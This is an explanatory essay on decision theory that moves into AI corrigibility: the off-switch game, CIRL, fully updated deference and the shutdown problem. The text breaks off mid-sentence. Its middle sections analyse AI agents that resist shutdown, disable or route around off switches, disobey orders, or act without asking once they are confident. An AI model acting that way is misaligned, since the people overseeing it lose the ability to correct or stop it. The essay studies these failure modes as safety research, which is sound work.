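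The restraint comes from the danger of the raid, so it weakens as the raid becomes safer. If success would only double his twenty sacks, a farmer indifferent to risk would need a 47% chance of success to go ahead. A farmer with logarithmic utility would need 77%, and one with α = 2 would need 95%. If the raid carried no risk, all three would take the grain unless they also cared who owned it.

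## When does the chance to learn make waiting worthwhile?

The farmers storing grain had to decide before they knew how the harvest would turn out, but some agents can wait and learn more first. The simplest case is when learning is free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an expected utility maximiser's choice. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, put the advice as "look before you leap if looking is free".

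When the chance of rain is 0.6, the walker can take an umbrella, for an expected utility of 5, or leave it, for 4. With a perfect forecast, the walker would take the umbrella only on wet days and average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A forecast that is right 80% of the time on both wet and dry days would give an average of 6. One that is right 60% of the time would leave the average at 5, because the chance of rain after a forecast of dry weather is still one half, which makes leaving the umbrella no better than taking it.

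In general, suppose an agent chooses an act a without knowing the state of the world s. If it chooses at once, its expected utility is:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s)·u(a, s)

If it first makes an observation with possible results e, its expected utility is:

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e)·u(a, s)

Looking before acting never lowers the agent's expected value. Let a* be the best act without looking. After any result e, the agent can still choose a*, so the act it chooses is at least as good as a*, given e. Averaged over all the results, a* is worth exactly what it was worth before, so looking first is at least as good as acting without looking, and strictly better unless some single act is best after every possible result.

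In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of this proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The theorem is about averages, so a forecast can still mislead the walker on a particular day.

### When free information can do harm

Good's theorem needs three conditions besides expected utility maximisation:

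- The information is free, counting money, time and lost opportunities.
- The agent expects to update by Bayes' rule, so that after seeing e its probability for each state is P(s, e)/P(e), and then to choose the best act by its new probabilities.
- Looking changes the agent's beliefs and nothing else that matters to the success of its acts.

The third condition often fails when other agents are watching. If the robot at the mountain hut surveys a stand of trees, the neighbour may notice and cut them first. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make information harmful.

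Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which looking leaves you worse off. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which points to one of the sixty minutes. A glance tells you which minute only to within one either way. You can buy a bet that the minute is odd or a bet that it is even, and each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, you should refuse both. But if you glance when the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens at every position, and you can work this out in advance, so you should not look.

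The example depends on the disputed idea that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that the glance had ruled out everything except 52, 53 and 54, you could infer that the hand was at 53. Anyone who thinks people can always tell what their evidence is can reject the example and still accept the theorem.

Agents that don't maximise expected utility may also lose from free information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across a range of plausible probabilities. Information can make this agent worse off if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can ignore the information.

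### Waiting before an irreversible step

Learning usually takes time, and waiting usually means giving up some benefits in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when the delay is worthwhile, using the development of wild land as an example. They found that if development can't be undone, the chance to learn more about its benefits is a reason to wait. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

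Suppose the owner of the hut could dam the stream in her valley. The dam would yield 2 units of utility this year. After that it would be worth either +10 or −12, with equal probability, depending on how much she turns out to miss the flooded meadow. Once she has built the dam, she can't remove it. Building now has an expected utility of:

2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−12) = 1

Never building is worth 0, so if she has nothing more to learn, she should build. But suppose she will know by next year how much the meadow matters. She can then wait, give up this year's 2 units, and build only if the news is good:

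½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The quasi-option value of leaving the valley alone is the value added by the prospect of learning. Without that prospect, leaving it alone this year is worth 0, because building next year would yield −1 on average and she would choose not to build. With the prospect of learning, leaving it alone is worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the whole decision, which is 4 here because learning raises the value of her best plan from 1 to 5.

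In this example, the owner waits only because she expects to learn the answer. An owner who already knew it would build at once in the good case and never in the bad one, so she would build this year half the time. An uncertain owner who expected to learn the answer would never build this year. With no prospect of learning, she would always build this year, so uncertainty alone makes her bolder.

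More uncertainty does strengthen the case for waiting if she will learn the answer. Suppose the later payoffs are +2 and −4, which have the same average as +10 and −12. Building now and waiting are then both worth 1, so she is indifferent. If the payoffs spread to +20 and −22, building now is still worth 1, but waiting is worth 10, because the good outcome is better and she can avoid the bad one.

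She shouldn't wait at any price, however. With the original payoffs, she should build now if this year's benefit is more than 6 units.

Waiting also has to bring news. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner could learn only by building, waiting would teach her nothing. She would do better to try a dam a tenth of the size, assuming that it brings a tenth of each payoff, and to finish it only if the results are good:

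0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) + ½ × 0.9 × 10 = 4.6

This is almost as good as free news, but she has to act to get it. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such trials exploration.

### When the chance to acquire will vanish

The same reasoning can favour acquiring something immediately. Suppose a seller offers the owner a pasture, today only. Fencing it would cost her 2 units this year. She would then find out whether keeping it is worth +10 or, because of debts attached to the land, −12. If the news is bad, she can hand the pasture back for nothing. Taking it is worth:

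−2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 3

Refusing the pasture is worth 0, so she should take it. If she expected to learn nothing, she should refuse, because keeping the pasture would be worth −3 on average and handing it back would leave her 2 units worse off. The prospect of learning again adds 5 units, this time to the value of taking the pasture. An owner who already knew the answer would take it half the time, while the uncertain owner always takes it. By this comparison, uncertainty with learning has made her more acquisitive.

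The dam and the pasture differ in which choice is harder to undo. To compare all the possible combinations, suppose acting brings some immediate benefit this year, followed by +10 or −12 unless she reverses the action. She learns which it will be before next year.

| Can she undo acting? | Can she act next year instead? | Act now if the immediate benefit is above |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 6 |
| No | No | 1 |
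| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | −5 |

The dam is in the top row, with an immediate benefit of 2, and the pasture is in the bottom row, with −2. When she can freely reverse either choice, she can take whichever is better this year, regardless of what she might learn later. When she can reverse neither, what she learns comes too late to change her choice.

Real decisions often have irreversible consequences whether one acts or waits. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that a firm has reason to delay an investment because it can't get the money back and can usually invest later. Environmental protection can involve the same kind of commitment. The OECD cites fishing fleets as an example of spending on equipment with a single use, and notes that the costs of a policy, like its benefits, may be irreversible. The economist Charles Kolstad observed that a society that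 installs pollution controls and then learns that the damage is slight can't instantly get rid of the equipment.

An agent also has reasons both to launch Bostrom's self-copying space probes now and to wait. It may never be able to recall them, which favours waiting. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which favours launching. The agent has to compare what it would lose by launching too soon with what it would lose by waiting too long, and this depends on its goals.

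### Can better information make an agent less careful?

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examined whether an agent that expects more information should always keep more in reserve. He compared two agents with the same doubts today, one of which will learn more before its next decision. If the first decision is all or nothing and permanent, as with the dam, the prospect of better information can only discourage commitment. Similarly, in his model of a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland, the planner paves less at first when he expects to learn more.

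It doesn't hold for savings. Suppose a farmer has thirty sacks of grain to live on for three years. Grain he saves in the first year keeps perfectly. He must sow any grain he saves in the second year, and each sack sown is equally likely to return half a sack or one and a half. As before, the marginal utility of c sacks is c^−α, so a larger α means extra grain loses its value faster. The table gives the number of sacks he should save in the first year.

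| α | Each sack returns exactly one | Uncertain return, no news | Uncertain return, known before the second year's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.00 | 19.77 | 19.89 |
| 1 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 20.00 | 20.49 | 20.43 |

Better information makes saved grain more useful, because the farmer can decide how much to sow after he knows the return. But it also means he can expect to be better off later, so he has less reason to eat less now. The first effect is stronger when α is below 1, and the second when α is above 1. For the farmer with α = 2, doubt increases saving and expecting to resolve it reduces saving, although both changes are small.

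Epstein gives a general test based on how the marginal value of the first-period choice, such as saving, varies with the agent's later beliefs. Better information raises that choice if the marginal value is convex in those beliefs and lowers it if the marginal value is concave. If it is neither, the effect is ambiguous, in that for some risk the agent would choose more if it lost one part of its information and less if it lost another.

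In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this test to a substance that may prove toxic. People consume some of it now and some later, and the later harm depends on how much has built up. Meanwhile, researchers learn more about how harmful it is. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, lack of full certainty may not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Gollier and his co-authors asked when the prospect of better science is itself a reason to consume less now.

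They found two opposing effects. Better science will let people consume more if the substance is safe and less if it isn't, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back today. Risk aversion measures the strength of this wealth effect. But future consumption will also vary more with the news, and prudence gives people a reason to prepare for that variation, as it did for the farmer with the uncertain harvest. Better information reduces early consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

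−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

Here v is the utility of later consumption. For the family of utility functions used in the table, prudence is (α + 1)/c and risk aversion is α/c, so the condition holds only when α is at most 1. When α = 1 (logarithmic utility), the two effects cancel. An agent can therefore be prudent and still not meet the condition. The farmer with α = 2, for example, saves more than the others against a risky harvest, but the prospect of better science would lead him to consume more of a possibly toxic substance now.

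The condition is also not always sufficient. It is sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to the HARA family, for which the inverse of risk aversion is linear in consumption. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues prove that better information can raise or lower early consumption, depending on the risk and on what people learn.

Irreversibility adds a reason for caution. If nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays, consuming less now leaves more room to respond to bad news. In a simulation with α = 0.5, the researchers considered news that would change the chance of severe damage from 50% to either 30% or 70%. Expecting this news cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when the build-up was irreversible. With logarithmic utility, only irreversibility made a difference. With α = 2, the two effects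 conflicted, and more information sometimes raised consumption. Published estimates of α range from 0.1 to 100, so these results don't show that agents who expect to learn will generally be careful in the meantime.

### Not knowing what one will want

So far the agent has known its own tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents that choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. An agent that knows its future tastes values a menu only for its best item, so it values two menus combined no more than the better one alone. Kreps allowed the agent to strictly prefer the combined menu to either one.

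Ahn and Sarver illustrate this with someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose each is equally likely to be her favourite, and the favourite is worth 10 and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her, and one that serves both is worth 10. Kreps proved that, given one further condition, an agent that never prefers a smaller menu behaves as if it had a list of possible future tastes t and valued a menu M at:

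Σₜ max u(a, t), taking the best item a in M for each taste

This has the same form as the second expression in Good's theorem, with future tastes in place of observations.

Such an agent has a reason to gather general-purpose resources. Suppose the owner of the hut will want one of four things next year, all equally likely: a sledge, a stove, a boat, or a walk in the old forest behind the hut. Getting what she wants is worth 1, and anything else is worth nothing. A sledge is therefore worth 1/4 to her today, while enough coins to buy a sledge, a stove or a boat are worth 3/4. If she finds the coins on the road, she gains by keeping them.

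She also has a reason to spare the forest, which no amount of money could replace. If she can still sell it for timber next year, at a price that would buy any of the three goods, the standing forest gives her all four options and is worth 1, while felling it today would leave her only the coins, worth 3/4. But if the only timber buyer leaves tonight, the standing forest is worth 1/4 and the coins 3/4, so she should fell it unless a walk there would be worth more than three times as much as any of the goods. In that case neither menu contains the other, so a preference for larger menus doesn't determine which she should choose.

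*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason for conservation. Under certain conditions, it has the same effect as giving more weight to future benefits. But the agent must foresee the relevant preferences. Ahn and Sarver describe agents that overlook a preference they will later have. For example, a forest owner who never considers that she might want to walk there will see no loss in felling it.

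London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for an agent that may be unsure what it already values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. Suppose the arborist values sharing it at 5 and fighting over it at 4. If she thinks further, she may see two ways to share it. She could take the seeds, which she values at 9, or the rind, which she values at 1. The average is still 5, but she can now propose to take the seeds and leave the baker the rind, which is the part he wants.

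In their model, pausing to reflect has a strictly positive expected value if the agent's present valuation equals the average valuation it expects to have afterwards, and if it might discover a difference between versions of an act. As with Good's theorem, the agent must subtract anything it loses by pausing. It might also learn about its goals by consulting someone else, as in the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot should let a person switch it off.

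### Paying to find out

Epstein's agents receive information as time passes, but he notes that other economists have studied agents that buy it. For those agents, information is one more thing to acquire, and they may also want whatever helps produce it, such as instruments, assistants or access to records.

An agent should pay no more for information than the information adds to its expected payoff. Suppose a surveyor could tell the owner today whether she would regret the dam. If the news was good, she would build at once and gain 12 units, and if it was bad, she would not build, so knowing today is worth 6 units on average. If she would otherwise never find out, her best choice is to build for an expected gain of 1 unit, so she should pay up to 5 for the survey. If the same news will arrive free next year, waiting for it is worth 5, so she should pay at most 1.

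Higher stakes raise the most she should pay for the survey only if she would otherwise never learn. With later payoffs of +20 and −22, that limit rises to 10, but it stays at 1 if free news is coming next year.

The second limit stays at 1 because the survey's only advantage over free news is a 50% chance of collecting the dam's first 2 units this year.

Having more options doesn't always make information more valuable. De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, compares diners at an unknown restaurant. A diner who will have both a starter and a dessert always values information at least as much as one who will have only a starter. But a diner who must choose between a starter and a dessert may value it more or less than the one who will have only a starter.

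Suppose the kitchen makes one of its two starters well and the other badly, and the diner doesn't know which is which. The good starter is worth 10 and the bad one 0, so finding out before ordering raises the diner's expected score from 5 to 10. If the diner could instead order a dessert that is certain to be worth 8, finding out would raise the expected score only from 8 to 10. An agent that has acquired a safe fallback may therefore have less reason to investigate its other options.

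## Does an agent unsure of its own goal defer to people?

The robot at the mountain hut may not know why its owner wanted a hundred logs. If it can't ask her or learn anything more, this doubt matters little. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wanted a full woodshed and a 40% chance that she wanted a warm hut.

| Plan | Value if she wants a full shed | Value if she wants a warm hut | Weighted average |
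|---|---|---|---|
| Store all the logs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Burn all the logs | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Store half and burn half | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An expected utility maximiser stores half and burns half. So would a robot with no doubts at all whose only goal was to maximise the last column. In general, if an agent gives probability pᵢ to the utility function Uᵢ, the expected utility of an act is:

Σᵢ pᵢ·E[Uᵢ] = E[Σᵢ pᵢ·Uᵢ]

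The right-hand side is the expected utility for an agent certain that its goal is the weighted average of all the candidates. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this result well known, but stress that it assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward.

Averaging over possible goals doesn't make an agent acquire less. If a second forest would help with every goal the robot considers possible, it would also help with their average. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an agent unsure whether it should make paperclips or staples can do well by filling half the universe with each. Doubt about the goal changes what an agent does only if the agent dislikes the risk of being wrong or can learn something.

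### Avoiding what the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot designed to avoid this risk. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward function that sends it to a target quickly and favours dirt paths over grass. She considers only maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes she probably chose a function that produces good behaviour on her own maps. Those maps contain no lava, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot can't infer from her choice what she wants it to do about lava.

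Suppose a robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and a detour would lower its reward by 2. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected utility drives straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each square by the lowest value it gets from any of a sample of plausible reward functions. The robot then treats lava as worth −10 and takes the detour.

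In tests, this robot crossed lava less often than one that took Alice's reward function literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when software first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the sorting made it harder for the robot to tell which of Alice's values to doubt.

The same rule makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The rule also needs a reference point, because the worst case depends on what the designer counts as zero. If staying at the start counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. If typical behaviour on the training maps counts as zero, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour, which worked best in these tests.

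### The off-switch game

An agent that can learn about its goal has a reason to hold back even if it doesn't mind risk. In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It aims to maximise her utility, but only she knows what U is. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

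A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can get only the better of acting and switching itself off, which is max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's incentive to defer can't be negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The incentive is strictly positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem on free information, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

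For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should defer, because deferring is worth 6 and acting is worth only 4, an incentive of 2. If the possible values of U, the action's value to the person, spread to +20 and −20, acting is still worth 4 but deferring is worth 12, so the incentive rises to 8. Spreading out the values without changing their average can never weaken the incentive, because the person blocks the worse outcomes and allows the better ones. A robot that already knows U gains nothing by deferring. It is indifferent between deferring and acting on its own knowledge if it is sure that the person will choose correctly, and otherwise it prefers to act on its own knowledge.

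The incentive also depends on the person's choice being connected to U. If a loose wire had an even chance of switching the robot off regardless of its plans, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to bypass the switch.

### When people make mistakes

Suppose the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−5) = 6 − 8e

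Deferring beats acting only if the error rate e is below 0.25. In general, the robot should defer if e is below Δ/E[|U|], where Δ is its incentive to defer and E[|U|] is the average size of the stakes. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| What the robot believes about U | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which it acts |
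|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +20, otherwise −20 | 4 | 12 | 40% |
| 60% chance of +10, otherwise −5 | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 90% chance of +10, otherwise −5 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.3% |
| 99% chance of +10, otherwise −5 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

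They also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5 and U is +10 or −5 as before, she wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 27% of the time. Deferring is worth about 4.7, still more than acting. If β is 10, deferring is worth only 3.6, so the robot should act. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

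*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of error can end deference. Rob, an AI assistant, thinks the value to Alice of booking a certain hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob should book without asking. An answer might mislead because Alice lies or deceives herself about what she wants, or because Rob mishears her.

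The example also shows that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. If 2% of her answers are misleading, doing whatever she says is worth 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob can therefore meet every condition of Good's theorem and still disregard her answer.

Some agents may not even want to listen, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer to avoid information. The theorem also requires Bayesian updating, which is computationally intractable in general. A sensible agent should allow for some chance that its updating will go wrong, and if it does, there are situations in which it should refuse free information.

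### Should the robot obey a mistaken order?

An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to infer what the person wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's own judgement, while one that infers the person's preferences can correct their errors. In the paper's simulations, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

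Neth accepts that disobedience can be rational from the robot's point of view, but points out that this is reassuring only if the robot started with reasonable beliefs. Suppose the robot is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. If it also thinks people might misreport their preferences, it may go ahead without asking. Making the robot unsure of its goal was supposed to spare designers from specifying the goal exactly. But if people can make mistakes, designers have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about the goal, which may be just as hard.

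### When the robot's doubts leave out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if those beliefs are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's goal by interacting with her. In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe one is always worth 1. She knows the value of the risky action, but the robot doesn't.

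One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot is still unsure what the risky action is worth, but it thinks the value is either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action's 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which lowers the person's expected value by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected value for the game is negative whatever she does.

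Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that chooses the risky one. This gives her 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch.

The designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but then a robot that was working properly would also seek shutdown. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down. A trivial gain or loss from taking the other route would then determine whether it avoids the switch.

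A robot's model of what a person wants can also go wrong by leaving something out. If the person cares about noise but the model includes only speed and cost, a sensible order to drive slowly at night looks like a mistake to the robot. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robots more obedient and didn't stop them from eventually learning what the person wanted.

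One proposal is a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If it can't, the robot should keep obeying after the trial. In simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) note in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some methods are more fragile than others. ("Corrigibility" means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.) Carey replies that an off switch is for cases in which everything else has failed. A switch that works only when the robot's beliefs are sound may not work when people need it.

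### What happens once the agent has learned enough?

Even an agent with sound beliefs may stop deferring to people once it has little left to learn about its goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against the approach of the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

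Arbital describes an agent that thinks one of three goals is right and that people know which one. When the agent starts to pursue the first goal, it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely to be right. Suppose pursuing a compromise between those two would be worth 4, and being switched off so that people can pursue the right one would be worth 6. Of these two options, the agent prefers to be switched off.

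But the agent could also avoid being switched off, find out which goal is right and pursue it itself. This might be worth 10 if the agent is more capable than people. If settling on the wrong goal would be worth 0, the agent prefers to stay on as long as it has more than a 60% chance of finding the right one. Uncertainty about the goal then makes it acquisitive, since it resists shutdown and gathers evidence to resolve the doubt.

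Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

Making the doubt impossible to resolve would not solve the problem. If the agent can't learn which goal is right from anything it observes, it can't learn this from people's behaviour, so it has no reason to defer to them. It then maximises the average of the remaining goals, as the robot with the logs did.

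Designers could also make the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants. In a simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra doubt was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Losing deference might be harmless if the agent learns the right goal. Arbital accepts that if designers could write initial beliefs that reliably led to the right goal, they could let the agent pursue it freely. The danger is an agent that has learned all it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would have a reason to ask people about colours, but no answer would make it abandon paperclips.

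### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

The original game has only one round, so a robot that switches itself off misses no later rounds. Freedman and Gleave describe a game with a hundred rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to try the other one. It therefore ignores the instruction, skips the round and proposes the other action next.

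Allowing the person to say "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this incentive. She can reject one action while keeping the robot available for others, so if she shuts it down, the robot can infer that nothing else it could do would help. But this again assumes that she doesn't make mistakes, and long plans are harder to judge than single actions.

A household robot that asked permission to pick up every mug would be practically useless. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the robot in the earlier example should ask only if 2 − 8e is greater than c, where e is the owner's error rate. If the owner errs 10% of the time, the robot should act without asking when c exceeds 1.2.

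Freedman and Gleave note that when the robots in their examples fail to defer, they typically pause or look for another action, and are unlikely to carry out the one the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their observation makes the hundred-round game somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't apply to a robot that acts without asking, or to Carey's faulty robot, which carries out the harmful action against instructions.

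### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything she needs to judge the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an AI assistant has written code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

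| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. With these choices, the average payoff over both versions is 1.

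They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant does ask, she knows the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. Overall this gives:

½ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 1.75

The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, although both want the same outcome. Garber and colleagues proved that if one knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can make all the decisions without loss. So the assistant can always defer to a better-informed person and never needs to defer to a less informed one.

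Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the best assistant always asks. If she can see the full version number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the assistant defer less. But if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

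Garber and colleagues argue that acting without asking could still do harm, even though it is the better policy in these examples, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person cares about. An assistant that skips a question for a small gain in the model's payoffs may be giving up something the model leaves out.

### Shutdown without doubt about the goal

Other researchers want even agents that are sure of their goals to accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with an impossibility theorem for agents that simply maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the world. Elliott Thornley's 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed,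 even if they must give something up to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. Thornley proposes dropping one of these conditions, completeness, which requires an agent comparing any two outcomes to prefer one or be exactly indifferent. For example, the robot at the hut could prefer a hundred logs to ninety if its owner will switch it off at noon either way. But it could have no preference between ninety logs with shutdown at noon and a hundred and fifty with shutdown at midnight. Adding ten logs to either option would not create a preference, whereas it would if the robot were exactly indifferent. With a suitable rule for choosing under uncertainty, such a robot would not give up any logs to change when its owner switches it off, even after it had learned exactly what she wanted.

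## Should a learner treat unfamiliar actions as promising or as dangerous?

A learner often can judge actions only from a record of what happened when it, or someone else, acted before. That record may be long for some actions and very short for others, and the learner has to decide how to treat the actions with short records.

Suppose the robot at the mountain hut scores each trip from 0 to 1 by how much of its load arrives dry. The road has averaged 0.6 over 100 trips, and a forest track has averaged 0.7 over 4. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows how far such averages can mislead. After n trips, the observed average plus the following margin exceeds the true average at least 95% of the time:

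√(ln 20 / 2n)

Subtracting the same margin gives a lower limit.

| Route | Trips | Average | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Track | 4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.31 |

An optimistic robot compares the upper limits and takes the track, while a pessimistic one compares the lower limits and keeps to the road. A robot that knew both true averages would take the track only if it was better. Optimism therefore makes the robot try the unfamiliar route more often than it would if it knew the averages, and pessimism makes it try the route less often, although both use the same margin of error.

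### When the learner can try again

Optimism suits an agent that learns from its own trials, because acting on an overestimate produces the evidence that corrects it. Suppose the track averages only 0.5 from now on. After 34 more trips, the track's upper limit falls below the road's, and the optimist goes back to the road, having lost about 3.4 points.

Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way. Suppose the track is really worth 0.7, but its first four trips averaged only 0.5. A robot that followed the averages would stay on the road, learn nothing more about the track, and lose 0.1 on every later trip. The optimist would try the track again, because the track's upper limit would still be 1.11.

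*On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins with introducing the upper confidence bound in 1985. They measured a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. They proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of trials for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind. They also found an optimistic rule that achieves this minimum rate in the long run. According to *Little Exploration is All You Need* (2023), a 2002 paper by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer first proved a logarithmic limit on regret that holds after any finite number of trials.

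Their rule, UCB1, picks the action with the highest value of:

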